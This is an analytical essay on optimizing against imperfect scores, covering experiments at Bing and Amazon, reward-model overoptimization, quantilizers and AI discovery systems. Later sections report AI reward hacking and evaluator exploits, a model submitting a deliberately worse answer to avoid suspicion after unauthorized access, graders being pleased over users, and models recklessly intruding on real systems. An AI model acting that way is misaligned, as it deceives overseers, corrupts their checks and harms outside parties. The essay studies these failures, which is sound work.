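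Azevedo and colleagues also calculated how strong a result should be before Bing launches an idea. If launching costs nothing, Bing should launch anything with a result more than 0.47 standard errors above zero, which is much more lenient than the usual test of statistical significance. If a launch costs as much as a 0.01% gain is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors. Making launches five times as expensive raises it only to 3.61, because a result that far above zero is probably real.

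A stricter rule can be right for a firm that fears losses. For one Netflix programme, Sudijono and colleagues calculated that the conventional 5% significance level would be best if the company weighed losses about 60 times as heavily as gains. A company might have reason to weigh losses that heavily if it suspected that its metric missed serious harm.

### Why hard selection works at Bing

Each Bing result is an average over millions of randomly assigned users, and each user's success rate lies between 0 and 1, so no single user can distort the average. The errors are therefore close to normal, while the true effects are heavy-tailed. This is the case in the table above where an extreme score nearly always reflects true value.

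By the 2019 estimates, about one idea in 290 improves the success rate by more than 0.1%. A typical test of a worthless idea would show a gain that large by chance only about once in 250,000 times. Bing should therefore discount small measured gains heavily and the largest ones hardly at all. If it wrongly assumed that true effects were normally distributed with the same variance, it would shrink every measured effect to about 40% of its size, so it would value a real gain of 1% at only 0.4%.

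If Bing had applied mild optimization by discarding the top 2% of its ideas as too good to be true, it would have lost about three quarters of its gains. The protection would have been of little use, as long as the success rate was what Bing wanted and the tests had worked properly.

The 2018 draft describes many experimental results as flukes caused by engineering problems. For example, if a test redirects users to the new version of a page but shows the old version directly, the new one loads more slowly and looks worse than it is. Adding more users doesn't reduce this kind of error. Azevedo and colleagues removed every experiment that showed signs of such problems, because a few large flukes could make normal effects look heavy-tailed. Undetected flukes would also weaken the case for trusting extreme results. If one test in 1,000 had a fluke that added more than 0.1% to its result, about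 a fifth of the gains above 0.1% would be false.

But rejecting every suspicious result can also mean losing real improvements. An alert that usually signals a bug once went off at Bing because a change had really increased revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone. Engineers could distinguish this from a bug by investigating that one result, which sacrifices less value than avoiding all extreme results.

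### Heavy-tailed measurements at Amazon

Randomization alone does not make errors thin-tailed. *Meta-Analysis of Randomized Experiments with Applications to Heavy-Tailed Response Data* (Tripuraneni, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2021) covers 699 randomized trials of changes to Amazon's supply chain. These trials compared groups of products instead of users, and a few products can dominate a group's average. The outcomes had an average density exponent of about 2.3, which is a tail index of 1.3. This heavy tail is in the individual observations within each trial, not in the quality of the ideas as at Bing. As with venture portfolios, averages of such outcomes become precise only slowly as the number of products grows.

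Tripuraneni and colleagues compared methods of estimating a change's effect, although the true effects were unknown. They split each trial in two, applied each method to one half, and checked its estimate against the plain difference in averages in the other half. That difference is noisy but right on average, so pooling the checks over 699 trials showed which methods were more accurate. Using the plain difference as the estimate was less accurate than every alternative in the main comparison. The best method replaced the most extreme 0.1% of values with less extreme ones, gave less weight to products likely to have large outcomes, and adjusted for each product's results before the trial.

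Trimming introduces a bias. In one trial, the most popular 20% of products accounted for nearly 80% of demand, so trimming could undervalue a change that mainly helped a few bestsellers. On average, the gain in precision outweighed this bias. Trimming also leaves the firm free to search hard among its ideas, because it limits the influence of extreme products within a trial without capping the trial's overall result.

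Amazon usually adopted a change only if its measured effect was positive and statistically significant at the 5% level. This rule was too strict, even though the measurements were noisy. Adopting every change with a result no worse than 1.2 standard errors below zero would have more than doubled the estimated financial gain. This makes sense if most changes that reach a trial are improvements, because a slightly negative result is then more likely to be bad luck. The best cutoff is uncertain, ranging from 2.4 standard errors below zero to 0.4 above, and the calculation ignores the cost of adopting a change.

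Ordinary online metrics can have similar problems. Gong (2025), in *Beyond Normality*, calculates that standard tests of many such metrics are reliable only with hundreds of millions of observations, far more than the 20 million users in a typical Bing experiment. A company should therefore check the distribution of its errors before treating an extreme result as a discovery.

### When teams respond to the score

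The Bing study treats ideas as random draws from a fixed distribution, but the people who propose ideas can respond to how the company judges their ideas. *Rewarding Noise* (Kessler 2026) models product teams that receive credit for the measured effects of their launches. Suppose all of a team's ideas are worthless, and it launches those with statistically significant gains. If the team spreads the same users over four times as many tests, it gets four times as many false positives and each one looks twice as large, so the team receives eight times the credit.

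The remedy is to give credit only after a Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks noisier results more. One part of Amazon began doing this in 2024. Compared with the same months a year earlier, the number of tests fell by about 15%, the typical standard error fell by over 30%, and the spread of true effects appeared to grow. Kessler estimates that testing became about 60% more valuable, although the company launched less than half as many changes. The rules for launching changed at the same time, so shrinkage may not explain all of these changes, but another part of Amazon that kept the old scoring showed no similar change.

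Kessler's finding in favour of fewer, more precise tests is compatible with the advice to Bing, because Azevedo and colleagues assume that the firm already shrinks its results correctly and doesn't reward anyone for luck. Without that correction, running many small tests would encourage teams to produce noise, and Kessler expects this temptation to grow as automation makes tests cheaper.

Neither study shows whether the metric tracks long-term value, so we can't tell whether the changes that raised it most were also the best in the long run. Bing's engineers consider two long-run measures of user engagement more important than the success rate, but they base most launches on short-run metrics because the long-run ones are hard to move. In the 2018 draft, results on both long-run measures varied no more than random error would explain. Measuring one of them as precisely as the success rate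 would take about 30 times as many users, or nearly 600 million per test. The draft's estimated tail index of about 4 for each would favour a few large tests over many small ones, but data this noisy are weak evidence about a tail.

The danger is greater when people design changes to move the metric. The 2018 draft mentions that slowing a website down can make clicks easier to detect, so engagement seems to rise while users have a worse experience. A team credited for engagement has a reason to look for more such changes. Shrinking noisy results would not screen out these changes, because a large test would measure the false gain precisely, and a firm that selected the highest scores would launch them.

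## Experiments on language models that optimize a flawed score

A search company rarely learns whether its metric tracks long-term value. Language model researchers can avoid this problem by choosing the true value themselves, training a flawed score to approximate it, and observing what happens as a system optimizes the score.

### How true reward rises and falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the design that later experiments followed. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and treated its scores, which they called gold rewards, as true value. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the large model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimized answers against one of the small models and used the large one to check whether the answers had really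 improved.

They improved at first and then got worse, while the small model's scores kept rising. For best-of-N, a simple formula described the gain in gold reward:

gain = d · (A − B · d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, A is how fast true reward rises at the start, and B is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it down. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the d inside the brackets. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula from results with N up to 1,000 and tested its predictions up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller B, so they withstood more optimization. The researchers attribute the eventual fall in true reward mainly to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

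According to the formula, gold reward peaks at d = A/(2B), and stopping too early in this setting loses little of the gain. Stopping at half the peak distance keeps three quarters of the peak gain, while going to twice the peak distance loses all of it. If the peak came at best-of-100, best-of-6 would get three quarters of the gain, and roughly best-of-5-million would lose all of it.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to achieve the same improvement. A KL limit that is safe for one method may therefore be too strict or too loose for another.

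*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found similar curves for methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The experiments used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true value, and the formula for reinforcement learning also fitted the results.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much optimization a given amount of preference data can support. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, and tested best-of-N with N up to 8,192. The peak gain grew roughly as the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Growth proportional to log M fitted almost as well, but growth proportional to M fitted badly.

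Their explanation treats the true values of answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than the best of 2M draws. For a normal distribution, that limit rises very slowly, by about a quarter when the number of comparisons goes from 3,000 to 300,000. If values followed a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 1.3, the same increase would make the best of 2M draws about 35 times as valuable. Preference data and the extra optimization they support could then be worth far more than these experiments suggest.

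### How heavy the errors are

A KL penalty can fail completely if the score's errors are heavy-tailed, so Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the scores from two public reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and another, Starling, with 7 billion. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by a chat model. The smaller model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normally distributed, as did Starling's scores on the written texts. Starling's scores on random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but it was unclear whether the tail was heavy in the formal sense.

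Random samples rarely reach the far tail, so they also ran an adversarial search, which changed a text token by token to raise Starling's score. The best text it found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats, but would raise the average score by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, best-of-N could pick the best of about 1.7 million answers. In these tests, rare exploits with enormous scores were not an easy way to get around the penalty.

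This is weak evidence about current systems. Both reward models are small and old, an error that occurs once in a million texts would probably not appear among 16,000, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2000 possible texts. Light-tailed scores also suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

The way reward models learn may keep their scores light-tailed. They usually learn from choices between two answers, and under the standard formula a five-point lead means that people prefer the higher-scoring answer 99.3% of the time. People might choose a cure over a competent but minor paper just as reliably whether the cure would save a thousand lives or a million. Training on those choices would then not lead the model to score the million-life cure much higher. A foundation that used such a model might be safe from enormous false scores, but it might also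 be unable to recognize when an output is enormously valuable.

These measurements also conflict with the earlier experiments. If errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, stronger optimization should keep increasing true value, but Gao and colleagues saw true value fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, because the features that earn undeserved points also make answers worse. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier-tailed errors than the public ones.

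### More cautious ways to select

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, looked for a selection rule that doesn't deteriorate as N grows. Their method uses a chi-squared penalty, which rejects answers that score below a cutoff and weights the others in proportion to how far their scores exceed it. Under a KL penalty, an answer's weight grows exponentially with its score.

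Experiments on school mathematics problems compared the chi-squared method with best-of-N, which chooses the highest-scoring of N answers, using several reward models. With the weakest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the chi-squared method raised it by 0.9%, a gain that chance could explain. With the largest reward model, the choice of method made little difference, as best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the chi-squared method by 12.4%.

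Huang and colleagues also prove a limit that applies to every selection rule. It depends on coverage, meaning how often the base model already produces the answers that an ideal policy would give. If the ideal policy always gives one particular answer, the coverage coefficient C is 1 divided by that answer's probability under the base model. In the worst case, any rule falls short of the ideal by at least

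¼ · √C · (typical error of the score)

where the typical error is the root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. For an answer with a probability of one in a million and a typical error of 0.001, the shortfall is 0.25, a quarter of the range if values run from 0 to 1. So even a score that is very accurate on ordinary proposals can't guarantee that the foundation will find a discovery its model almost never writes.

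*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the chi-squared method as too conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike, whether or not the reward model is likely to misjudge them. It proposes training a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then subtracting the network's prediction error from each answer's score. The network predicts badly when an answer is unfamiliar, so unfamiliar answers lose more. On school mathematics, ordinary best-of-N reached 79.3% accuracy and then fell to 71.5% at N = 512, where the adjusted version scored 81.1%.

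On a set of harder reasoning tasks, ordinary best-of-N fell from 17.3% to 1.7%, while the adjusted version scored 11.0%. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most familiar-looking answer did best, at 22.1%. This rule works when correct solutions resemble one another, but a foundation that used it would reject almost every great discovery because such discoveries look unfamiliar.

Many systems also filter out unsafe answers before choosing the highest-scoring one. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show how choosing the highest score can undo the filter. If 1% of a model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe answer, best-of-100 returns an unsafe answer 63% of the time and best-of-500 99% of the time. If one group's scores have a sufficiently heavier tail, the chosen answer almost always comes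 from that group once N, the number of answers sampled, is large enough. A larger search can therefore also become safer, if the scores of safe answers have the heavier tail.

Capping the chi-squared divergence limits this effect for any N. Suppose one in 10,000 of the answers that pass the filter is unsafe. A policy with a divergence of 99 from the distribution of those answers returns an unsafe one at most about 10% of the time. A 1% quantilizer has the same divergence but returns an unsafe answer at most 1% of the time. Neither method corrects the filter's mistakes.

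Direct tests of quantilizers are less informative. Carey's quantilizers consistently beat systems that maximized the proxy, but they did not consistently beat plain imitation. More recently, the robot-control experiments mentioned earlier tested a similar idea by spreading the choice over several high-scoring candidates. Best-of-N experiments also provide indirect evidence, because best-of-N has the same cap as a quantilizer with q = 1/N. The rise and fall of true reward in those experiments therefore suggests that a quantilizer's q can be too small as well as too large.

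### When training teaches a model to please its grader

All these selection rules assume that the system producing the answers doesn't try to exploit errors in the score. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for models that can manipulate the proxy. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that reinforcement learning can push a model in that direction.

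Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that didn't include safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained each copy on invented documents about what the grader (the program that scores the model's work) rewards. One copy's documents claimed the opposite of the other's, so if the copies then behaved differently, the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader.

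One test made the model choose between finishing a coding task and keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they implied that it rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time in the same two cases. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers. The model's sensitivity to differences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

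These results undermine the assumption that a score's error is fixed before optimization begins. Someone who measures the error on an early version's answers may badly underestimate it for a later version that has learned to look for mistakes in the score. The results don't show how often released models behave this way, since the versions tested had no safety training and the size of the trend varied between tasks.

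These experiments also weaken the case for using a heavily trained model as the base distribution. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's ordinary proposals exploits the scorer. A 1% quantilizer then picks an exploit at most 1% of the time. If further training raises the rate to one in 100, the guarantee disappears, because exploits could fill the whole top 1%. The foundation might do better to sample from an earlier version of the model, even if its proposals are less impressive.

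Discarding suspiciously high scores may not help either. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### What restraint costs

Stopping optimization early can sacrifice a lot of reward even without heavy tails. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule that stops optimization before true reward can start to fall. In simulated environments much simpler than language models, the rule prevented every decline but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Waiting for the proxy to level off would give up less reward but isn't safe. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true reward may begin to fall while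 the proxy is still improving, so a good stopping rule needs separate evidence about quality.

In the reinforcement learning runs of Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, because the gold reward depended on how far the model had moved from the original, whatever the strength of the penalty. They warn that this may depend on the training settings. The penalty also widened the gap between the small model's scores and the gold reward, so they left it out of their other experiments.

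The penalty can also block rare solutions when the score only marks answers right or wrong. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, and the original model finds a problem's only solution once in a million attempts. With a penalty strength β of 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of that solution by e^10, or about 22,000, so it still gives the solution only about 2% of the time. Halving β raises this to 99.8%. If a great discovery could score 1,000 instead of 1, a β of 0.1 would hardly limit how often the best policy produced it. When scores are bounded, though, β limits how rare a solution can be in the original model and still become common after training.

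Several recent methods for training reasoning models leave the penalty out. This makes sense for mathematics and programming, because a program can check the answer, which leaves fewer scoring errors to guard against, and because useful reasoning may look very different from the original model's text. But an automatic check can still have loopholes. Højmark and colleagues found that a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b trained to cheat on tests followed the grader's supposed preferences far more than the unmodified model did.

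Dropping the KL penalty doesn't necessarily produce more novel solutions. With the penalty, the best policy keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of any two answers with equal scores. If the original model writes a familiar proof 1,000 times as often as an unusual one and both are correct, the trained model should do the same. Without the penalty, a model trained on a right-or-wrong score can score just as well if it never produces the unusual proof.

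Training on people's preferences can narrow the range further if people favour familiar answers. With β at 0.1, a bias of 0.3 points against an unfamiliar answer makes it 20 times less likely relative to a familiar one. Grant reviewers who mark down novel proposals could have this effect on the foundation's model.

### Why these tests understate the price of caution

Most of these experiments measure true value on a scale where extremely high values are impossible or very rare. Huang and colleagues count right and wrong answers in their main tests, as does *From Curiosity to Caution*. GPT-4's verdicts give a win rate that can't exceed 100%. Aouad and colleagues model value as normally distributed. Such tests can show that restraint prevents a decline in true value, but not how much value it would sacrifice if one answer could be worth thousands of times as much as another.

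The difference is large even with a perfect score. The table shows how much of the improvement from best-of-1,000 a system keeps with best-of-10.

| Distribution of true value | Share of the improvement kept |
|---|---|
| Right or wrong, with one answer in five right | 87% |
| Normal | 47% |
| Pareto, tail index 3 | 12% |
| Pareto, tail index 1.3 | 2% |

A developer who tested both settings on school mathematics could reasonably conclude that the milder one performs almost as well, but the foundation would lose nearly all of the improvement by adopting it.

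In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) reject satisficers and quantilizers. They argue that weaker optimization restricts everything a system plans and does, so they don't expect the gain in safety to justify the loss in performance. When value is heavy-tailed and the score is accurate, the calculations above support their argument.

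But their judgement is a prediction, and they cite no measurement of how much performance restraint loses. They acknowledge that developers haven't tried most methods of this kind in frontier systems and call for more experiments. Whether restraint lowers performance also depends on how well the maximizer's score works. On school mathematics, best-of-512 was about eight percentage points less accurate than a milder search using the same reward model, so restraint would have improved performance.

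A system also doesn't have to be restrained in everything it does. The foundation could let its system optimize fully when it checks a calculation or searches for relevant papers, where mistakes are easy to catch, and use a quantilizer only to choose among projects that might do serious harm. The foundation would still risk missing a great discovery when choosing projects, but the rest of the system's work would be unaffected.

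## AI systems built to find a single best result

Some AI systems already optimize as hard as they can on problems where a computer can test every attempt. Their users want one record-breaking result, such as a faster program or a tighter mathematical bound, and a failed attempt costs only a few cents of computing, so average performance matters little. Suppose one model scores 1 on every attempt, while another scores 2 once in a hundred attempts and 0 otherwise. The second model averages only 0.02, but a thousand attempts will almost certainly include a 2.

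Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, built a system on this principle. TTT-Discover trains a language model on the one problem it has to solve, and its training maximizes

log E[ exp(β · R) ]

Here R is an attempt's score, E is the average over attempts, and β sets how much the top scores count. A larger β means stronger optimization here, whereas in earlier sections β was the strength of a penalty. When β is near zero, the objective is higher for the model with the better average. As β grows, the objective divided by β approaches the model's highest possible score. In the example, the second model has the higher objective once β exceeds about 4.6.

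For a heavy-tailed score, this objective is infinite at any β above zero, because a heavy tail decays more slowly than any exponential. It is finite for any real batch, but with a fixed β one enormous score would take nearly all the weight. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β to keep the weights within a set KL divergence of equal weighting. *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) sets this divergence at log 2 in its version of the method. If one attempt in a group of 64 beats 63 tied ones, it gets about 31% of the weight, or twenty times an equal share, however large its lead.

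Each training step is therefore fairly mild, since it has the same divergence as a random choice from the better half of a group. But fifty such choices in a row could make a result 2^50 (about 10^15) times as likely. TTT-Discover also keeps a KL penalty, but this doesn't limit how much more likely any single output can become.

The system also builds on its earlier attempts. It chooses starting points by the best result each has led to, ignoring the average, and gives extra credit to those it has rarely tried. A run makes 512 attempts in each of 50 rounds, 25,600 in total, and costs about $500 per problem with the open model gpt-oss-120b. Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the results with the best human work and with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model:

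| Problem | Best human | Best-of-25,600 | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| GPU program, microseconds on an H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest 39 (higher is better) | 566,997 | 554,171 | 567,062 |
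| Removing noise from blood-cell data (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.71 |

The GPU result is a rare measurement of how much restraint can worsen results. Best-of-25,600 cannot make any output more than 25,600 times as likely as it was originally, and its best program took over four times as long to run as TTT-Discover's. A quantilizer with the same cap would probably do only slightly better. Reusing earlier attempts explains most of the difference. On the same problem, training without reuse reached 5,274 microseconds, reuse without training reached 2,061, and using both reached 1,203.

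TTT-Discover set records on some problems, but it only matched the best known circle packings, fell short of an earlier AI result on a second autocorrelation inequality, and did not beat the top human entry in another GPU competition. Its improvement on the Erdős problem was about 0.01%. The score does not measure whether such a small gain leads mathematicians to anything important, so these records are weak evidence about the heavy tail of true value.

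### Losing variety

Concentrating on the best attempts can make a search too narrow. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) sorted TTT-Discover's correct programs by kind of algorithm. On four mathematical problems, variety fell to an average of 0.65 bits by round 5, or about 1.6 equally common kinds. Riaz and colleagues then trained five variants of the model together and rewarded attempts on which the variants disagreed. This kept variety at about 1.42 bits, or 2.7 kinds, and improved the best result on three of the four problems.

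Feng and colleagues tried a different bonus. They trained a small network to predict how each token would change the language model's internal state, and rewarded the model for unlikely tokens whose effects the network predicted badly. The bonus improved average results over three runs on five of six mathematical problems. The programs also varied more, although Feng and colleagues caution that more varied code does not necessarily contain more varied ideas.

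*HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) leaves the problem-solving model unchanged and trains a second model to write the first model's search procedure, including its instructions and tools. A search that tried 32 procedures per round scored 2.52 on circle packing, compared with 2.07 for the best narrower search. The wider search also used more resources, and each setting had only one run.

Some restraint can help a search even when the score is perfectly accurate. A poor early attempt may lead to an excellent later one, just as a highly novel paper may attract few citations at first. A system that always builds on its highest-scoring attempt so far will seldom discover whether a lower-scoring one would have led to a better result.

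### Exploiting the scoring program

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, searches without training its language model. The model writes programs, a scoring program tests them, and the model revises the better ones in repeated rounds. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems. It improved on the best known result for 23 of them and matched it for 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). The improvements were small, and Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of them in a few months.

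Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited flaws in how they had set up a problem. For example, a scoring program might check that a function is positive at a few sample points, leaving it free to be negative between them. They built protections into several scores:

| Problem | Possible exploit | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Find a convex polygon in which every corner has four others at equal distance | Move some corners almost together or very far apart | Fix the polygon's overall size and penalize very short sides |
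| Make seven infinite cylinders all touch one another | Use nearly parallel cylinders, for which rounding errors are large | Require every contact to lie within a fixed cube |
| Place points so that no chosen number of them form a convex polygon | Put points almost on top of one another or almost in a line | Reject any such arrangement |

Protection can also exclude real solutions. In a problem about points and lines, ordinary computer arithmetic was unreliable for checking whether a point lay exactly on a line. Georgiev and colleagues therefore allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. This made the check exact but ruled out some valid arrangements. The search would have missed any discovery among them, much as a mild optimizer misses one when it doesn't search far enough.

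Exploits remained common when other people used AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments over three months. In one case, the system created a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. A second AI model looked for known loopholes before each experiment and caught many, but others appeared during the search. The mathematicians learned to run a short search, inspect the results, repair the score and start again.

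An implausibly good result can reveal a flaw in the scoring. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that decide which parts of a text a language model should keep in memory. Two of four runs scored exactly as well as a model that kept everything. The scoring program had not checked whether the evolved programs stayed within their memory limit. The researchers added that check, corrected the programs and tested them again.

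In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer could make common GPU operations 10 to 100 times faster. Outside programmers soon found that a program with one of the most striking reported speedups ran slower than the standard version. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found a flaw in the evaluation code that let some programs avoid the correctness check. As with the revenue alert at Bing, investigating the extreme results would have been better than discarding them, because rerunning the fastest programs with independent evaluation code would have caught the exploits and kept any real breakthroughs.

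Replacing the scoring program with a language model introduces other weaknesses. In *Gaia2* (2026), an AI agent in training learned to put increasingly complex code into its answers, which led the judge model to accept failures as successes. An extra check on style stopped this exploit. *ThetaEvolve* (2025), which describes another discovery system, calls for a hand-designed "unhackable evaluator". Such an evaluator is a reasonable aim for circle packing, but nobody knows how to build one for the foundation's research proposals.

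### What a check can establish

Mathematical proof allows the strictest checks. On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture...* (Radar Digital, December 2026) reports that a team of AI agents produced the proof under a mathematician's guidance and that a computer checked the main theorems. A sound proof checker rejects invalid proofs however many attempts the system makes. Limiting the search would therefore make a proof harder to find without making an accepted one more reliable.

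The checker does not test whether the theorem is the one people wanted. Google DeepMind ran its mathematics system Aletheia on 700 Erdős problems listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (2026) reports that experts then reviewed the proposed solutions that passed an AI check. Of the 200 they could clearly grade, 137 were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but relied on a misreading of the problem, often one that made it trivial. Only 13 solved the intended problem, and about five of those seemed to be new.

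A proof checker would have rejected the 137, but it could have accepted the other 50 if the formal statement had contained the same misreading. AI systems have become much better at mathematics since then. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample to Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which had stood since 1946, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Getting better at proofs reduces invalid proofs more directly than it reduces misreadings of the problem. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* argues that mathematical discoveries by AI need either a computer-checked proof or an expert's confirmation. The Aletheia results suggest that even when a computer has checked the proof, an expert should read the formal statement for misreadings.

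Tests in engineering and biology leave more room for error. The organizers of the GPU competition confirmed that TTT-Discover's program met their rules, but said its lower-precision arithmetic could cause instability in full-scale use. A biologist who reviewed the noise-removal result warned that better scores may not lead to new biological insights. Both results did improve the scores, but these concerns were about outcomes the scores didn't measure.

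The foundation would need a very accurate test because discoveries are so rare. If a test passed all five discoveries but also 1% of the ordinary projects, it would pass twenty ordinary projects for every discovery. If it passed only 0.01% of the ordinary projects, about one would get through.

AI judges of research are far from that accuracy. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better proposal in 92 pairs about AI safety. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, versus an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do as well as that model about 4% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely because this was the best of several models. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (November), Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so progress in mathematics does not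 seem to have carried over to this kind of judgement.

If both the judge's scores and the ranking of proposals followed a simple normal model, each of the foundation's discoveries would have only about a 10% chance of reaching the top hundred with 60% agreement, and about a 70% chance with 77% agreement. A foundation with the weaker judge would therefore lose little by showing restraint instead of insisting on the highest score, as with the lotteries for research grants, and restraint would still protect it against exploits. When the check is exact, restraint sacrifices more value and gives less protection.

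### When the search itself does harm

Even a perfect check of the final result does not cover what a system did to obtain it. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. A score for completing a security exercise does not include damage to an outside company, so a better check of the solution would not have prevented the harm.

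The earlier calculation of hidden harm assumed that rejected outputs do no damage. That is true of a proposal nobody funds, but an agent's failed attempt can do damage before the system rejects it. If the average uncontained attempt does harm c, then the expected harm from 25,600 attempts is 25,600c, which equals the worst-case harm from using the winner of best-of-25,600. The total could be higher for a system that trains as it searches, because later attempts no longer come from the original model.

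Choosing mildly among the finished results would not undo any of this, so the system needs containment during the search. Ma and colleagues, for example, block network access for the tools their system writes and hide the scoring code from those tools. They acknowledge that nobody outside the project can yet verify these protections. In Anthropic's incidents, one wrong setting turned a contained test into a real intrusion, which shows why verification matters.

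### Searching hard and acting cautiously

These results favour a design that separates searching from acting. The system searches as hard as it can in a contained environment, independent tests check what it finds, and people introduce the result gradually. The foundation could use such a system to design a battery material. The search would run in simulation, a laboratory not involved in the scoring would make and test the best candidates, and a manufacturer would try the winner in a few devices before selling it widely.

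Caution need not mean choosing a less valuable result. With accurate scores and a tail index of 1.3, a random pick from the top ten of 100 candidates is worth roughly 25 on average, compared with about 136 for the best. When the foundation can test the best candidate further and withdraw it if problems appear, it should usually do that instead of picking at random.

Randomizing is more attractive when problems would appear too late to reverse. If the hard search had made every candidate ten times as valuable, a random pick from the top ten would be worth about 250, still more than the best candidate without that search. But Taylor's limit on harm would no longer apply, because the pool would not come from a trusted base distribution. The foundation would have to estimate the average harm in the new pool before relying on a quantilizer again.

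The design works best when testing is fast, cheap and hard to game. TTT-Discover currently needs a score that improves gradually, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues leave problems with rare or unverifiable successes to future work. Many valuable projects are like this. A drug's side effects may take ten years to appear, and no contained trial can show how an economic reform would affect a whole country.

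### When tests are scarce

Even good tests can become a bottleneck when AI makes ideas easier to produce. For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These figures are self-reported, and Google helped produce the study, but they fit its conclusion that the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking.

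As the backlog of proposals grows, the foundation relies more on untested scores. Suppose it can afford 100 pilot projects a year. Its scoring model has to select the top 10% of 1,000 proposals for testing, but the top 0.1% of 100,000. The foundation then depends much more on extreme scores, which are the least like anything in the model's training data. As a result, more of the pilots may be proposals that exploit the model's errors, even if the proposals are as good overall as before.

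The foundation could use mild optimization to decide which proposals to test. It might give 80 pilots to the highest-scoring proposals and the other 20 to proposals chosen at random from the top 10%. If the score is accurate, this loses some of the benefit of the larger search, but the top proposals still get tested. If the score is inaccurate, comparing the two groups' pass rates will show, before the foundation has paid for any full projects, that its highest scores mean little.
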